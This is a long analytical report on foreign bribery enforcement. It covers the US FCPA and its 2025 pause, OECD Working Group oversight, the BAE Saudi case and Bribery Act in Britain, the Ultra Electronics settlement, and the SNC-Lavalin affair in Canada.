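FCPA enforcement was busiest during the four years of Trump's first term, although he had called the FCPA a "horrible law" in 2012. Cases take years to build, so enforcement figures early in a presidency largely reflect investigations that the previous administration opened.

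Several changes around 2004 and 2005 made cases easier to bring. In *United States v. Kay*, a federal appeals court held in 2004 that a bribe to "obtain or retain" business could be for lower customs duties or taxes, or for a permit, as well as for a contract. The Justice Department first used a non-prosecution agreement to settle an FCPA case late that year, and first used a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2005. Prosecutors no longer had to be ready to prove every corporate case in court, and they came to settle about three quarters of them with such agreements.

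Companies also began to report their own violations. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It required listed companies and their auditors to assess internal controls and publish the results, and senior officers to certify the accounts personally. A manager who found a suspicious payment now had more reason to report it, since the authorities are more lenient with companies that come forward. According to Christensen and colleagues, self-reporting became the most common way cases came to light. Of the cases for which they had details, nearly 75 percent included an accounting violation and 63 percent included a bribery charge.

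Specialist staff and rewards for informants helped keep US enforcement high, though some of these measures came too late to explain the initial rise. The SEC set up its FCPA unit in January 2010, and Congress created the agency's whistleblower programme later that year. The programme pays informants a share of the penalties that their information brings in. It covers all securities violations, not only foreign bribery, and its awards reached roughly $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

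The Convention also mattered because American investigators needed records held in other countries. Foreign agencies did not assist in any case against a non-American company before 2005. Over the whole period they assisted in 53 of 101 such cases, and the help usually came from the company's home state. Of the 101 companies, 99 were from parties to the Convention. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* describes the result as a near-global enforcement regime that American prosecutors built by acting on their own. Other governments co-operated but mostly did not become strong enforcers themselves.

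According to the OECD, the Working Group adopted its Phase 4 report on the United States in October 2020. Mondaq's *OECD Working Group Commends US Efforts to Improve FCPA Enforcement* describes the report as full of praise for the country's prominent role. Its modest recommendations included keeping data on how cases came to light and considering more protection for whistleblowers at unlisted companies. The Working Group also wanted the Justice Department to publish whether it had extended or completed each settlement agreement, and it wanted lawyers and accountants to be required to help detect laundered bribes.

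### How firms changed their investment

Christensen and colleagues studied whether this enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. The answer depends on who else is subject to the law. If only American firms risk punishment, they withdraw from corrupt markets and competitors replace them, with little effect on the amount of bribery. No firm gains an advantage when nearly all competitors face the same risk, and officials may find it harder to extract bribes because every bidder has a credible reason to refuse.

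They first used United Nations data on direct investment from 135 countries into 145 others between 2002 and 2012. They compared investment before and after the end of 2004, separating investors from parties to the Convention from those in other states, and countries with a high risk of corruption from those with a low risk. If investors worldwide had lost interest in risky countries, investment from both groups should have fallen. A fall only among investors from the parties would suggest that enforcement was the cause.

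After enforcement increased, investment from the parties into high-risk countries fell by about 2.9 percent, measured relative to the size of the investing economy. American investment did not fall more than that of other parties. The decline was about the same whether or not a company's home state enforced its own foreign bribery law, so American prosecutors probably caused more of it than home-state prosecutors did.

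This comparison cannot rule out some other change around 2005 that affected only companies from the convention's parties, such as new accounting standards. The study therefore also compared companies from the same home countries with and without an American listing or a substantial American business. Those with American ties cut their capital spending in high-risk countries by about 16 percent more than the rest.

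Part of this was the cost of compliance. Companies whose structure makes it hard to maintain good internal controls cut spending by 26 percent more than those with simpler structures. Buyers subject to the FCPA spent about 43 days longer examining acquisitions in high-risk countries. Walmart, which settled a bribery case in 2019, had paid $613 million for investigations and $294 million for a compliance programme, on top of a $282 million penalty.

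The results are good evidence that American enforcement influenced foreign companies, but they do not show how much bribery it prevented. The study measured investment, so it does not distinguish between honest and dishonest companies that stay out of corrupt countries. Investors from countries outside the Convention did not fully replace the lost investment overall, so high-risk countries received less foreign investment.

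### The pause and the new guidelines

On 5 February 2025, the day she took office, Attorney General Pam Bondi told the Justice Department's FCPA unit to concentrate on bribery that helped drug cartels and other international criminal organisations. Five days later, Trump went much further with Executive Order 14209, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), which gave Bondi 180 days to review FCPA policy. During that time, prosecutors could not open an investigation or bring a case unless she made an exception. She also had to review every existing case and consider "remedial measures" for past ones.

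Investigations stalled. *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* (Johnson, 2025) reports a Paris lawyer's account of being told to stop helping US authorities with an active investigation that they shared with French prosecutors.

The review led to different results in cases that looked fairly similar. Gordon Coburn and Steven Schwartz, former executives of the technology company Cognizant, faced trial over an alleged $2 million bribe for building permits in India. Prosecutors told the court they had completed the review and would go to trial. An acting US attorney then asked for more time, and a later one, Alina Habba, had the case dismissed in April. The SEC dropped its parallel lawsuit in July "as a policy matter". But prosecutors went ahead with their case against Carl Zaglin, an American executive who had bribed Honduran officials to buy police uniforms. A jury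 convicted him in September, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. According to Gibson Dunn, defence lawyers learned whether investigations of their clients would continue but received no detailed reasons.

The department also ended several companies' obligations under old settlements early, including those of Glencore, ABB and Honeywell's subsidiary UOP. The head of the Criminal Division said it had refused far more requests for early release than it had granted.

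The pause ended on 9 June, almost two months ahead of schedule, when Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). They tell prosecutors to consider whether the bribery:

- had links to a cartel or another transnational criminal organisation, including through shared money launderers or officials whom it had also bribed
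- deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete, or otherwise injured them
- threatened national security, in sectors such as defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure
- showed strong signs of corrupt intent by particular people, such as large payments or elaborate concealment

These factors are not exhaustive, and a case need not meet all of them. Prosecutors should not pursue routine courtesies, and they should consider whether a foreign authority is willing and able to take the case. From the start of an investigation, they must also consider the disruption to lawful business and the effect on a company's employees. The head of the Criminal Division or someone more senior must approve every new investigation.

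Lisa Miller, who helped supervise the department's Criminal Division until January 2025, told Johnson that the guidelines changed the tone more than the substance, since prosecutors had always tried to focus on serious offences. She expected the dismissals and staff cuts to have more effect in the short term. The FCPA unit reportedly shrank from 32 prosecutors to 15 between January and July, and to about a dozen by the end of the year.

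### Who has faced charges since the pause

Different counts show very few cases in 2025. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) found seven Justice Department actions, two of them against companies, plus one company that avoided prosecution by giving up its profits. That was the lowest total since the firm began counting in 2010. The table shows the companies that the department publicly charged, settled with or formally declined to prosecute between the end of the pause and July 2026.

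| Company | Home state | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Mutual | United States | August 2025 | No prosecution; gave up $4.7 million in profits |
| Smartmatic | United Kingdom | October 2025 | Indictment; trial due in January 2027 |
| TIGO Guatemala | Guatemala, with a parent in Luxembourg | November 2025 | Deferred prosecution agreement; $118.2 million |
| Balt | France | March 2026 | No prosecution; gave up $1.2 million in profits |
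| Scoular | United States | July 2026 | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The TIGO Guatemala case fits the new priorities closely, because some of the cash the company used to bribe legislators came from drug trafficking. Smartmatic, a maker of voting machines, is the first company the department has indicted under the FCPA since 2010. The charges concern alleged bribes to an election official in the Philippines. Smartmatic has sued Trump's allies over their claims about the 2020 election, and it asked the court to dismiss the indictment as vindictive. Prosecutors deny any political motive. They said that Smartmatic had rejected a settlement offer in July 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026).

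Individuals made up most of the 2026 caseload, and many of their cases were old. Berko's indictment dated from 2020. In May a former finance director of the waste company Stericycle pleaded guilty to charges from 2024. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports two more guilty pleas, by Jald Jensen and Charles Finkel. Jensen, a sales manager whose employer had settled in 2012, was a fugitive until police arrested him in Panama in May. Prosecutors first accused Finkel, a former executive, in a sealed complaint in 2022. These convictions show that prosecutors are finishing cases, but they are little evidence of how many new ones are coming.

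Prosecutors brought some new cases against individuals. In March a grand jury indicted a former Balt executive and a Belgian consultant over payments to a doctor at a French public hospital. Ramón Rovirosa was the first person to stand trial in a case brought after the pause. In December 2025 a jury convicted him of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company, but in April 2026 the judge overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not called the translators of crucial Spanish messages as witnesses. The government has appealed, and Rovirosa is free for now.

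In May 2026 the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss charges against Gautam Adani, an Indian billionaire, and several others over an alleged $265 million bribery scheme for solar contracts. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) cites media reports that Adani's lawyers had mentioned an offer to invest about $10 billion in the United States. The judge demanded a better explanation. Prosecutors replied that India could handle the matter better than they could and denied that any promise of investment had played a part. In July, Adani swore that he knew of no such promise in exchange for the dismissal.

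The SEC has retreated further than the Justice Department. The executive order did not apply to the SEC directly, but one of its enforcement officials said in March 2025 that the agency would follow the department's lead. It brought no FCPA case in 2025, and according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), it had brought none in 2026 by mid-July. Its FCPA unit is no longer listed in its directory of specialist units, and the unit's chief retired without a successor. The agency also closed investigations into companies such as Stryker, which makes medical devices. Adani and a nephew agreed to pay the SEC $18 million without admitting wrongdoing, but that case was about misleading investors. Whistleblower awards under all the securities laws fell to about $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, a tenth of the amount two years earlier.

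The Justice Department seems to expect more FCPA work. In June 2026 it advertised for new lawyers in its FCPA unit, the same month that three more said they were leaving.

### Whether enforcement handicaps American exporters

The government justifies the retreat by arguing that American companies are barred from practices their competitors use freely. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) called this an uneven playing field. The executive order said national security depends partly on American companies gaining access to critical minerals and deep-water ports. A Chinese competitor that can bribe the responsible minister may win the mining rights. The order also said that enforcement had become unpredictable and punished "routine business practices in other nations".

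Some research supports the government's position. Several studies that Christensen and colleagues review found that foreign companies moved into corrupt markets as American ones became more cautious after 1977. Another study found that Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 reduced the value of British companies with operations in corrupt countries, while competitors without British ties gained value. Companies can therefore lose business when a strict law covers them but not their competitors.

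Nicola Bonucci and two former chairs of the Working Group, Mark Pieth and Drago Kos, replied within days of the order in a letter to Bondi that they wrote with others. They argued that a long pause would expose American companies to more demands for bribes and to prosecution abroad, and would give up a deterrent that had protected those companies from corrupt foreign competitors. They also pointed out that most defendants over the previous decade had not been American. According to Global Finance's *Anti-Bribery Backpedal*, half of the corporate defendants and 62 percent of the individual defendants from 2015 to 2024 were foreign, and foreign companies paid $6.1 billion of the $8.3 billion in the ten largest settlements.

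Bonucci accepted that the complaint about an uneven playing field was fair from 1977 to 1999, before the Convention took effect. Pieth found it ironic that American diplomats had promoted the treaty to other countries in the 1990s as good for competition.

The investment study is better evidence of how the FCPA affects American companies than the figures on foreign defendants, because a company can lose business because of the law without ever being charged. The study suggests that American firms had no extra disadvantage compared with companies from other parties to the convention once prosecutors began to pursue foreigners as well. If those prosecutions stop, American companies that still obey the law could be at a disadvantage again. Most will probably have to obey it, since the statute is unchanged and a later administration could still prosecute them.

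The government's argument is stronger when applied to competitors from countries outside the Convention. The study found that some non-party countries that already had investments in high-risk markets invested more there, though not enough to replace what the parties withdrew. Its investment data end in 2012, so it does not measure how much business Chinese companies have won since.

Parts of the government's own policy also support the critics. The guidelines prioritize schemes that deprive American companies of contracts, and according to a footnote, foreign companies have committed "the most blatant bribery schemes". In July 2026 the administration put a 25 percent tariff on Brazilian imports, partly, it said, because Brazil did too little to enforce its anti-bribery laws. The administration evidently thinks weak enforcement elsewhere harms American business.

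### What the Working Group did

The new policy is hard to reconcile with Article 5, which bans weighing national economic interest. Trump ordered Bondi to prioritise "American economic competitiveness with respect to other nations". Bonucci told Johnson that the guidelines might breach the article. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) noted that the Justice Department had not generally considered economic interests when deciding whether to open a case.

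The government has a partial defence, because the Convention leaves prosecutors their discretion and the guidelines say they do not focus on nationality. Preferring cases with American victims is also different from dropping a case to protect an American exporter. But the order gave competitiveness as a reason to enforce less, which is much closer to what Article 5 was meant to prevent.

The Working Group discussed the order at its next meeting, on 11–14 March 2025. According to the OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2025), the United States gave an oral update, other parties expressed concern, and the Group asked the United States to report again in June.

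Accounts conflict on whether the United States attended the March meeting. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) states that it did not, which cannot be quite right if the United States gave an update there. Johnson reports only that the Justice Department was absent and came back in June. Another part of the government may have spoken in its place. According to the record, the American contribution to the regular round of country updates was postponed until June, which would be consistent with the Justice Department's absence. The United States therefore seems to have participated less for one meeting, and it did not leave the Working Group.

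In June the American delegates presented the new guidelines and said their country remained committed to prosecuting foreign bribery. Members asked about corporate liability, resources and legal assistance to other states, then requested a written update for December on pending and new cases, staffing and any changes at the SEC. The update had a half-hour slot on the December agenda.

The Working Group put the United States on the agenda of all three of its 2025 meetings, which resembles expedited reporting, the mildest measure in its guide. It was firmer with some smaller countries. At the March meeting, it decided to write to the Spanish and Norwegian justice ministers about slow progress and to summon Denmark's ambassador over late reports.

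Pieth thought the OECD should have responded publicly to the pause. The OECD had a reason to be careful, because the United States is its largest financial contributor. In 2006, when Pieth chaired the Working Group, the group openly criticised the British government for stopping an investigation into an arms company's dealings with Saudi Arabia.

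## Political pressure on prosecutions in the United Kingdom and Canada

The investigation that Pieth's group criticised was into contracts held by BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, to supply military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes serious fraud and corruption, dropped the investigation in December 2006 after Saudi representatives threatened to end co-operation against terrorism. In 2018, Canada's prime minister and his staff pressed the attorney general to let SNC-Lavalin, a Montreal engineering company, settle a foreign bribery case. She refused, and the prosecution continued. Both states had agreed in Article 5 not to let economic interests or relations with other states influence such decisions.

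### How the BAE inquiry ended

The SFO opened its investigation in July 2004. BAE had been selling aircraft to Saudi Arabia since the 1980s under a series of contracts called Al-Yamamah, and it hoped to sell the Saudis a new fighter, the Typhoon. *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (Moses, 2008) gives a detailed chronology, based on documents the government disclosed after two campaign groups took the SFO to court.

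In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents and consultants. BAE's solicitors asked the attorney general to stop the inquiry, arguing that it would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and almost certainly lose Britain its largest export contract in a decade. Matthew Cowie, the SFO official in charge of the case, replied by setting out the terms of Article 5, which forbids letting either consideration influence an investigation.

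The attorney general then asked the rest of the government for its views, using a procedure named after Hartley Shawcross, who described it as attorney general in 1951. Ministers may tell the attorney general about facts that bear on the public interest, but they must not say what the decision should be. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, replied that the government had assumed it could raise the matters listed in Article 5 early in an investigation. He mentioned the aircraft sales, then counter-terrorism and stability in the Middle East. Cowie advised his superiors that any big inquiry into defence contracts would have consequences, so Article 5 would have no real effect unless it applied however serious they were. In January 2006 the attorney general and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, decided to continue the investigation.

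That summer the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives told the prime minister's chief of staff that unless the inquiry stopped, there would be no Typhoon contract and the close intelligence and diplomatic relationship would end. The Sunday Times named Prince Bandar bin Sultan as the person who delivered the threat. The government did not dispute this in court, but the prince was not a party to the case and had no chance to answer the allegation. At first the attorney general still refused to give way. Helen Garlick, the SFO's assistant director, pointed out that the government had made the same arguments a year earlier and the consequences it feared had not followed.

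Wardle changed his mind over the next few weeks. He met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times and recalled the ambassador's warning that "British lives on British streets were at risk". Suicide bombers had killed 52 people in London in July 2005, and by December even Garlick was asking how the SFO could defend its inquiry if it led to another attack. Wardle considered asking BAE to plead guilty to limited charges. But on 8 December the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote personally to the attorney general. Blair acknowledged what Article 5 prohibited but still mentioned the difficulty for the Typhoon negotiations. He based his request, however, on national security.

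Wardle ended the investigation on 14 December. The SFO said it had given no weight to commercial interests or the national economic interest.

The attorney general had also come to doubt the evidence. BAE denied bribery and said the Saudi state had approved its payments. Such approval might have been a defence under the law at the time. Wardle thought the case was stronger than the attorney general did, but because Wardle gave security as his reason for stopping the investigation, no court ever decided which of them was right.

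### The Corner House judgments

The campaign groups Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade asked the High Court to review the decision. In April 2008 Lord Justice Moses and Mr Justice Sullivan ruled that it was unlawful. They held that an official may submit to a threat against the course of justice only if a court is satisfied that there was no alternative. Nobody had told the Saudis that such a threat could not legally succeed, or considered whether withdrawing help against terrorism would breach a UN Security Council resolution. The judges accepted Wardle's account of his reasons, but observed that ending the inquiry had suited the government commercially and diplomatically, and that a future government might use a threat as a pretext if courts let officials yield too readily.

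The judges found Article 5 harder, because English courts do not normally apply a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of national law, and Parliament had not done so with this article. They thought they could examine Article 5 anyway, because Wardle and the attorney general had publicly defended the decision as consistent with it. They agreed with the government that prosecutors may take national security into account. The article leaves investigations to each party's own rules, and the Working Group had reviewed the British, Canadian and German rules, which all allow for national security, and had not objected.

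Moses recognised that this concession left the article with very little effect. A state that wants to protect its officials from a bribery inquiry will threaten whatever the investigating state values most. If the threat comes from a powerful ally, that will include intelligence, so damaging relations will nearly always damage security too. The judges could find no rational way to separate intelligence-sharing from the rest of Britain's relationship with Saudi Arabia. Wardle had not explained how he separated them, beyond saying that harm to relations did not concern him "in and of itself".

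The campaigners proposed borrowing a test from the general law of state responsibility. Under that law, a state that pleads necessity to excuse breaking an obligation must show that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation. The state cannot be the sole judge of whether it has met these conditions. On this test, Wardle would have had to show that no step short of closing the case would have averted the peril, including the limited guilty plea he had been considering a week earlier.

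The judges saw no other way to make Article 5 achieve its purpose, but they declined to rule on the point, an approach they called "cautious, perhaps pusillanimous". If each national court interpreted the article for itself, the parties would end up with different duties, and the Convention assigned the task of securing a common interpretation to the Working Group. The judges had also already found the decision unlawful on another ground.

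The House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling in July 2008. In the leading opinion, summarised in New Law Journal's *R (on the application of Corner House Research and others)* (2008), Lord Bingham called the High Court's no-alternative rule novel and unsupported by authority. Bingham said the proper question was whether Wardle had stayed within the discretion that Parliament gave him. Wardle had acted with extreme reluctance and taken expert advice. The SFO had also considered trying to persuade the Saudis to withdraw the threat, but the ambassador thought this would not work. Bingham doubted whether a responsible official could have decided otherwise. Baroness Hale agreed with the result but regretted it, according to New Law Journal's *Decision right, message wrong* (2008).

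The Lords also held that a treaty that has not been made part of national law does not limit a power that Parliament has granted by statute. They relied partly on Wardle's evidence that he would have stopped the inquiry even if Article 5 had forbidden it. Transparency International's *TI (UK) regrets the end of the judicial review* (2008) concluded that British courts would not enforce the article, so only the Working Group could find that Britain had breached it.

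### From the 2008 review to the Bribery Act

The Working Group had acted before the courts did. In January 2007, a month after the inquiry ended, it announced "serious concerns" about whether the decision was consistent with the Convention, in a statement that the International Development Committee's *Select Committee on International Development Written Evidence* reproduces. In March it ordered a further examination of Britain (OECD, 2007). This repeat of Phase 2 covered British bribery law as well as the BAE decision. Examiners from Canada and France visited London in April 2008, and the Working Group adopted their report that October.

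The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008) reports that the government left many of the examiners' 125 questions unanswered, including some about BAE. Moses noted that a Foreign Office official had also omitted the explicit threat when describing the case to the Working Group in early 2007. By June of that year the government had publicly admitted withholding key information, according to Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007). The examiners relied instead on the chronology in the judgments and on documents from the court case, and would have known much less without the lawsuit.

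The examiners thought that Article 5 should bind every decision to investigate or prosecute, whether or not an official chose to consider it. They were particularly worried by the weight the Lords had given to what Wardle would have done anyway, because a future director could consider the article, decide that the national economic interest should prevail, and defend the decision in the same way. They also found the SFO's independence weak, because the attorney general appointed its director and could end the appointment. Wardle's contract was renewed for only one year soon after he and the attorney general had disagreed in public about the BAE evidence.

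The Working Group told Britain to consider reopening the investigation, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008). The Working Group said that its doubts about compliance with Article 5 had grown and that the Lords' ruling did not remove them. The criticism was severe, but it did not declare a breach. The SFO did not reopen the case.

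The Working Group had more success with its demand for a new law, which it had been making since December 1999. British prosecutors relied on statutes of 1889 and 1906 and an old common-law offence, none of which originally mentioned foreign officials. Parliament amended them in 2001 but left their main elements unchanged. The government produced a draft bill in 2003 but dropped it in 2005 after a parliamentary committee criticised it. It then consulted the public again and in 2007 referred the matter back to the Law Commission, an official law-reform body that had already reported on it in 1998.

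In 2008 the Working Group required Britain to submit quarterly written reports on its legislation. It also warned that if Britain did not legislate, business partners and development banks might check British companies more closely. Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) described the country as on "probation". The Law Commission published its proposals that November, the government introduced a bill a year later, and Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010.

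The Act has a specific offence of bribing a foreign official, but its main innovation is section 7, which makes it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery. Under the old law, prosecutors generally had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". In a large group, few people are that senior, and they rarely arrange bribes themselves. Under section 7, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business or an advantage for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services on its behalf, such as an employee, an agent or sometimes a subsidiary. Prosecutors need not show that any director knew. The company's only defence is to prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain, wherever the bribe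 takes place.

Prosecutors could therefore use Section 7 against the railway company whose headquarters asked no questions about its agent's commission, if the company were British. They would need to prove that the subsidiary or the agent was working on the parent's behalf and meant the bribe to benefit the parent. Showing that the parent owned the subsidiary and received its dividends might not be enough. If they proved both points, the parent's failure to ask about the commission would count against it, because a company with adequate procedures would have asked.

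The Working Group probably deserves more credit for the Act than the newspapers, the campaigners or the American authorities, though not all of it. It had been recommending reform for almost ten years, and the Law Commission for even longer. The BAE case turned a technical complaint into a public embarrassment. Newspapers had reported allegations about the company's payments for years, and the High Court based its account of the threat partly on a press report. The campaigners lost their case but forced the disclosure of documents that provided much of the review's substance.

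American prosecutors did more to punish BAE than to change British law. Garlick had warned in December 2006 that they might take up the case if the SFO dropped it, and they did. In March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiring to make false statements to the US government, including about its measures against bribery, and was fined $400 million. The charges described benefits and payments connected with the Saudi contracts but did not accuse BAE of bribery. The plea cannot have prompted the British bill, which was already before Parliament, although the American investigation had been public since 2007. In Britain, BAE admitted only to keeping poor accounting records for a radar sale to Tanzania and paid £30 million, mostly for the benefit of Tanzanians.

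### British cases up to the Ultra settlement

The first British conviction for foreign bribery came in August 2008, between the examiners' visit and their report. The managing director of a small security company received a five-month suspended sentence for paying two Ugandan officials £83,000.

Much larger cases followed the Bribery Act. Most ended in deferred prosecution agreements, which Parliament introduced in 2013 and a judge must approve. Rolls-Royce, like BAE a major supplier to the armed forces, agreed to pay £497 million in Britain under one of these agreements in January 2017. The judge, Sir Brian Leveson, acknowledged that a conviction would harm the defence industry, employees and pensioners, but called the national economic interest irrelevant to the decision. The commodities trader Glencore pleaded guilty and paid £276 million in 2022.

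After that, the SFO had no success against a company for foreign bribery until 1 May 2026, when it settled with Ultra Electronics, a British defence and aerospace group. Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) reports a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million towards the SFO's costs. The settlement was the agency's first deferred prosecution agreement in five years and followed the collapse of another major bribery investigation.

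The agreement covers three counts of failing to prevent bribery, and *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd* (Hilliard, 2026) sets out the facts. In Oman, Ultra's staff budgeted 800,000 rials, about £1.3 million, for a "third man" who could secure an airport technology contract worth at least £150 million. After their joint venture won the contract in 2011, it paid that sum to an Omani consultancy. Both sides agreed that an official was probably meant to receive at least some of the money. In Algeria, an Ultra executive arranged large commissions for agents on two projects, apparently to bribe senior officials, but both bids failed. Under section 7, the SFO did not have to prove that the parent company's board knew about any of this. Ultra accepted that it had lacked adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

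Ultra did not benefit from the bribery, since Oman cancelled the contract in 2015 and the company reported a loss of £31.8 million. The legal process was slow. Ultra reported itself in March 2018, after an Algerian agent's business partner had threatened to sue over unpaid fees. Settlement talks began in 2021, but the SFO left them in November 2022 because it did not accept the company's analysis of the Omani payments, which Ultra had disclosed only that July. New owners replaced the management and co-operated fully. The SFO has decided not to charge any individual. The penalty was small for a group with annual revenues of at least £651 million at the time of the payments, but there is no sign that ministers tried to protect the company.

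### SNC-Lavalin

In February 2015 Canadian prosecutors charged SNC-Lavalin with fraud and foreign bribery allegedly committed between 2001 and 2011. They accused the company of paying close to $50 million to public officials for contracts in Libya, according to JURIST, a legal news service. A conviction could have barred the company from federal contracts for ten years. At the time, it was working on several of Canada's largest public projects, including a bridge and a light rail system in Montreal.

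Canada had no equivalent of a deferred prosecution agreement, and from early 2016 the company lobbied the government to create one. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau met its chief executive and told an adviser to look into the idea. In 2018 Parliament passed the change as part of a government budget bill, which called the new settlements remediation agreements. The new law copied Article 5's list of forbidden considerations and barred prosecutors from weighing them when deciding whether to negotiate with a company accused of foreign bribery.

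On 4 September 2018 Canada's director of public prosecutions, who runs the federal prosecution service, told the office of the attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, that she would not invite SNC-Lavalin to negotiate. Wilson-Raybould could legally overrule the director, but only by a written directive that would normally have to be published, and she decided not to.

According to an August 2019 report by Canada's Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, Mario Dion, Trudeau met Wilson-Raybould on 17 September 2018 and asked her to look again, citing about 9,000 jobs at risk. He also raised the coming election in Quebec and mentioned that he represented a constituency there. She complained of political interference, but his staff went on to ask whether she could intervene in SNC-Lavalin's own court challenge to the prosecutor's decision. They also urged her to take advice from someone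 like a former chief justice, without telling her that the company's lawyer and a prime ministerial adviser had already approached that judge. The prime minister's office was also reading legal opinions written for SNC-Lavalin, which Wilson-Raybould had not seen.

The last attempt was a telephone call on 19 December from Michael Wernick, the most senior civil servant, who told her that Trudeau wanted a solution. She recorded the call. In January Trudeau moved her to another ministry, and in February the Globe and Mail reported the pressure.

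Trudeau argued in his defence that jobs, pensions and the company's suppliers were legitimate public interests. Some of Dion's witnesses agreed and cited an article by the man who headed the OECD when governments adopted the Convention. He argued that the words "national economic interest" were included to stop governments from excusing bribery as necessary for exports, and said he did not recall anyone discussing jobs. The new settlement law was also meant to protect innocent employees and shareholders. One legal expert told a parliamentary committee that it was a "logical paradox" to make prosecutors consider those people while ignoring the national economy.

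Dion found no support for the narrow reading in the treaty or its Commentaries. He thought Leveson's remarks in the Rolls-Royce case cast further doubt on it, although Trudeau's lawyers used the same passage to argue that prosecutors may weigh harm to individuals. Dion left the question open because he concluded that only the prosecutor could weigh or exclude such arguments, and that the prime minister should not have been putting them to the attorney general at all. He found that Trudeau had broken section 9 of the Conflict of Interest Act, which forbids officials to use their position to improperly further someone else's private interests. The Act provides no penalty for this. Nine witnesses had told Dion that they held relevant information covered by cabinet secrecy, but the government refused to release it.

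The Working Group reacted quickly. In March 2019 it publicly expressed concern about the accusations, reminded Canada of Article 5 and asked for an update at its June meeting. Also in March, a court rejected SNC-Lavalin's challenge to the prosecutor's decision.

The case ended in December 2019, when SNC-Lavalin's construction subsidiary pleaded guilty to fraud over the Libyan payments and agreed to a fine of C$280 million. Prosecutors dropped the bribery charge and the charges against the parent, and the group could still bid for federal work. A few days earlier, a jury had convicted a former senior executive, Sami Bebawi, of bribery and other offences. The political pressure had not produced a remediation agreement, but the plea bargain spared the company most of the harm that Trudeau had feared.

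In February 2023, prosecutors reached a remediation agreement with a former Canadian subsidiary of Ultra Electronics over alleged bribes in the Philippines, as Hilliard mentions. The Working Group completed its Phase 4 review of Canada later that year. At its meeting of 17–20 March 2026, it adopted a follow-up report on how Canada had carried out the review's recommendations, according to the OECD (2026).

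### What Article 5 achieved, and the case for security

Article 5 helped the British investigators for about a year. The SFO opened the BAE inquiry shortly after a Working Group visit in 2004, when examiners found little sign that British investigators and prosecutors knew of the article. By late 2005 they were citing it against BAE and the Cabinet Office, and the inquiry continued until the government relied mainly on national security to oppose it. Officials knew which reasons the article prohibited, so it may have changed the reasons they gave more than it changed their decision. Blair's letter is consistent with this, since it mentions the article before appealing to national security.

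In Canada the article was part of national law, so prosecutors had a statutory reason to ignore the company's economic arguments. But other protections probably mattered more. A separate prosecution service had made the decision, and Wilson-Raybould, the attorney general, could only have overruled it publicly. She was also prepared to lose her position. Dion based his finding on prosecutorial independence, a constitutional principle that Canada would have had without the Convention. Wilson-Raybould also faced an easier choice than Wardle, because nobody told her that people would die if the case went on.

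A state has a serious argument for putting security first in such a case. Governments have a duty to protect life, and they are unlikely to have given it up in a bribery treaty that does not mention it. The High Court quoted a passage from a 1923 case at the Permanent Court of International Justice, the first world court, in which a dissenting opinion held that doubtful treaty language should not be read as limiting a state's right to protect its security. Because it is from a dissent, the passage is weaker support than the High Court suggested. Most people would also hesitate to risk a terrorist attack for a prosecution that might fail.

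An exception for security gives the most protection to bribery in countries that can make the most serious threats, and it rewards them for making those threats. A member of parliament asked Wardle whether other governments might now make similar threats, and he admitted that his decision had not taken that risk into account. Bonucci and Maia Daniel describe fair competition as a collective good that lasts only if each party polices its own companies. An arms exporter that sees a rival's government close a case for the sake of an important customer has less reason to accept prosecution by its own government.

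The necessity test would allow the exception while keeping it narrow, but someone outside the government would have to check the evidence. The Working Group is poorly placed to do this because a reviewed state need not show it secret intelligence. Even the High Court judges, who saw the government's unredacted letters, said that a court could not assess how great the danger was. Wardle could not judge it independently either, and had relied on the ambassador and on ministers who wanted the inquiry to end.

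## France's move from few convictions to large settlements

The Working Group complained in 2012 that France had hardly any foreign bribery investigations, unlike in the BAE and SNC-Lavalin cases, where politicians put pressure on investigations already under way. The OECD (2012) counted five convictions for foreign bribery in the twelve years since France had made it a crime. Four were of individuals in three small cases, and the fifth, of a company, was under appeal. Less than eight years later, Airbus agreed to pay France more than €2 billion in a single settlement.

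France is therefore the clearest test of whether a weak enforcer can become a strong one. It now settles with companies for large sums, but it is still poor at finding cases and winning them in court.

### What held French prosecutors back

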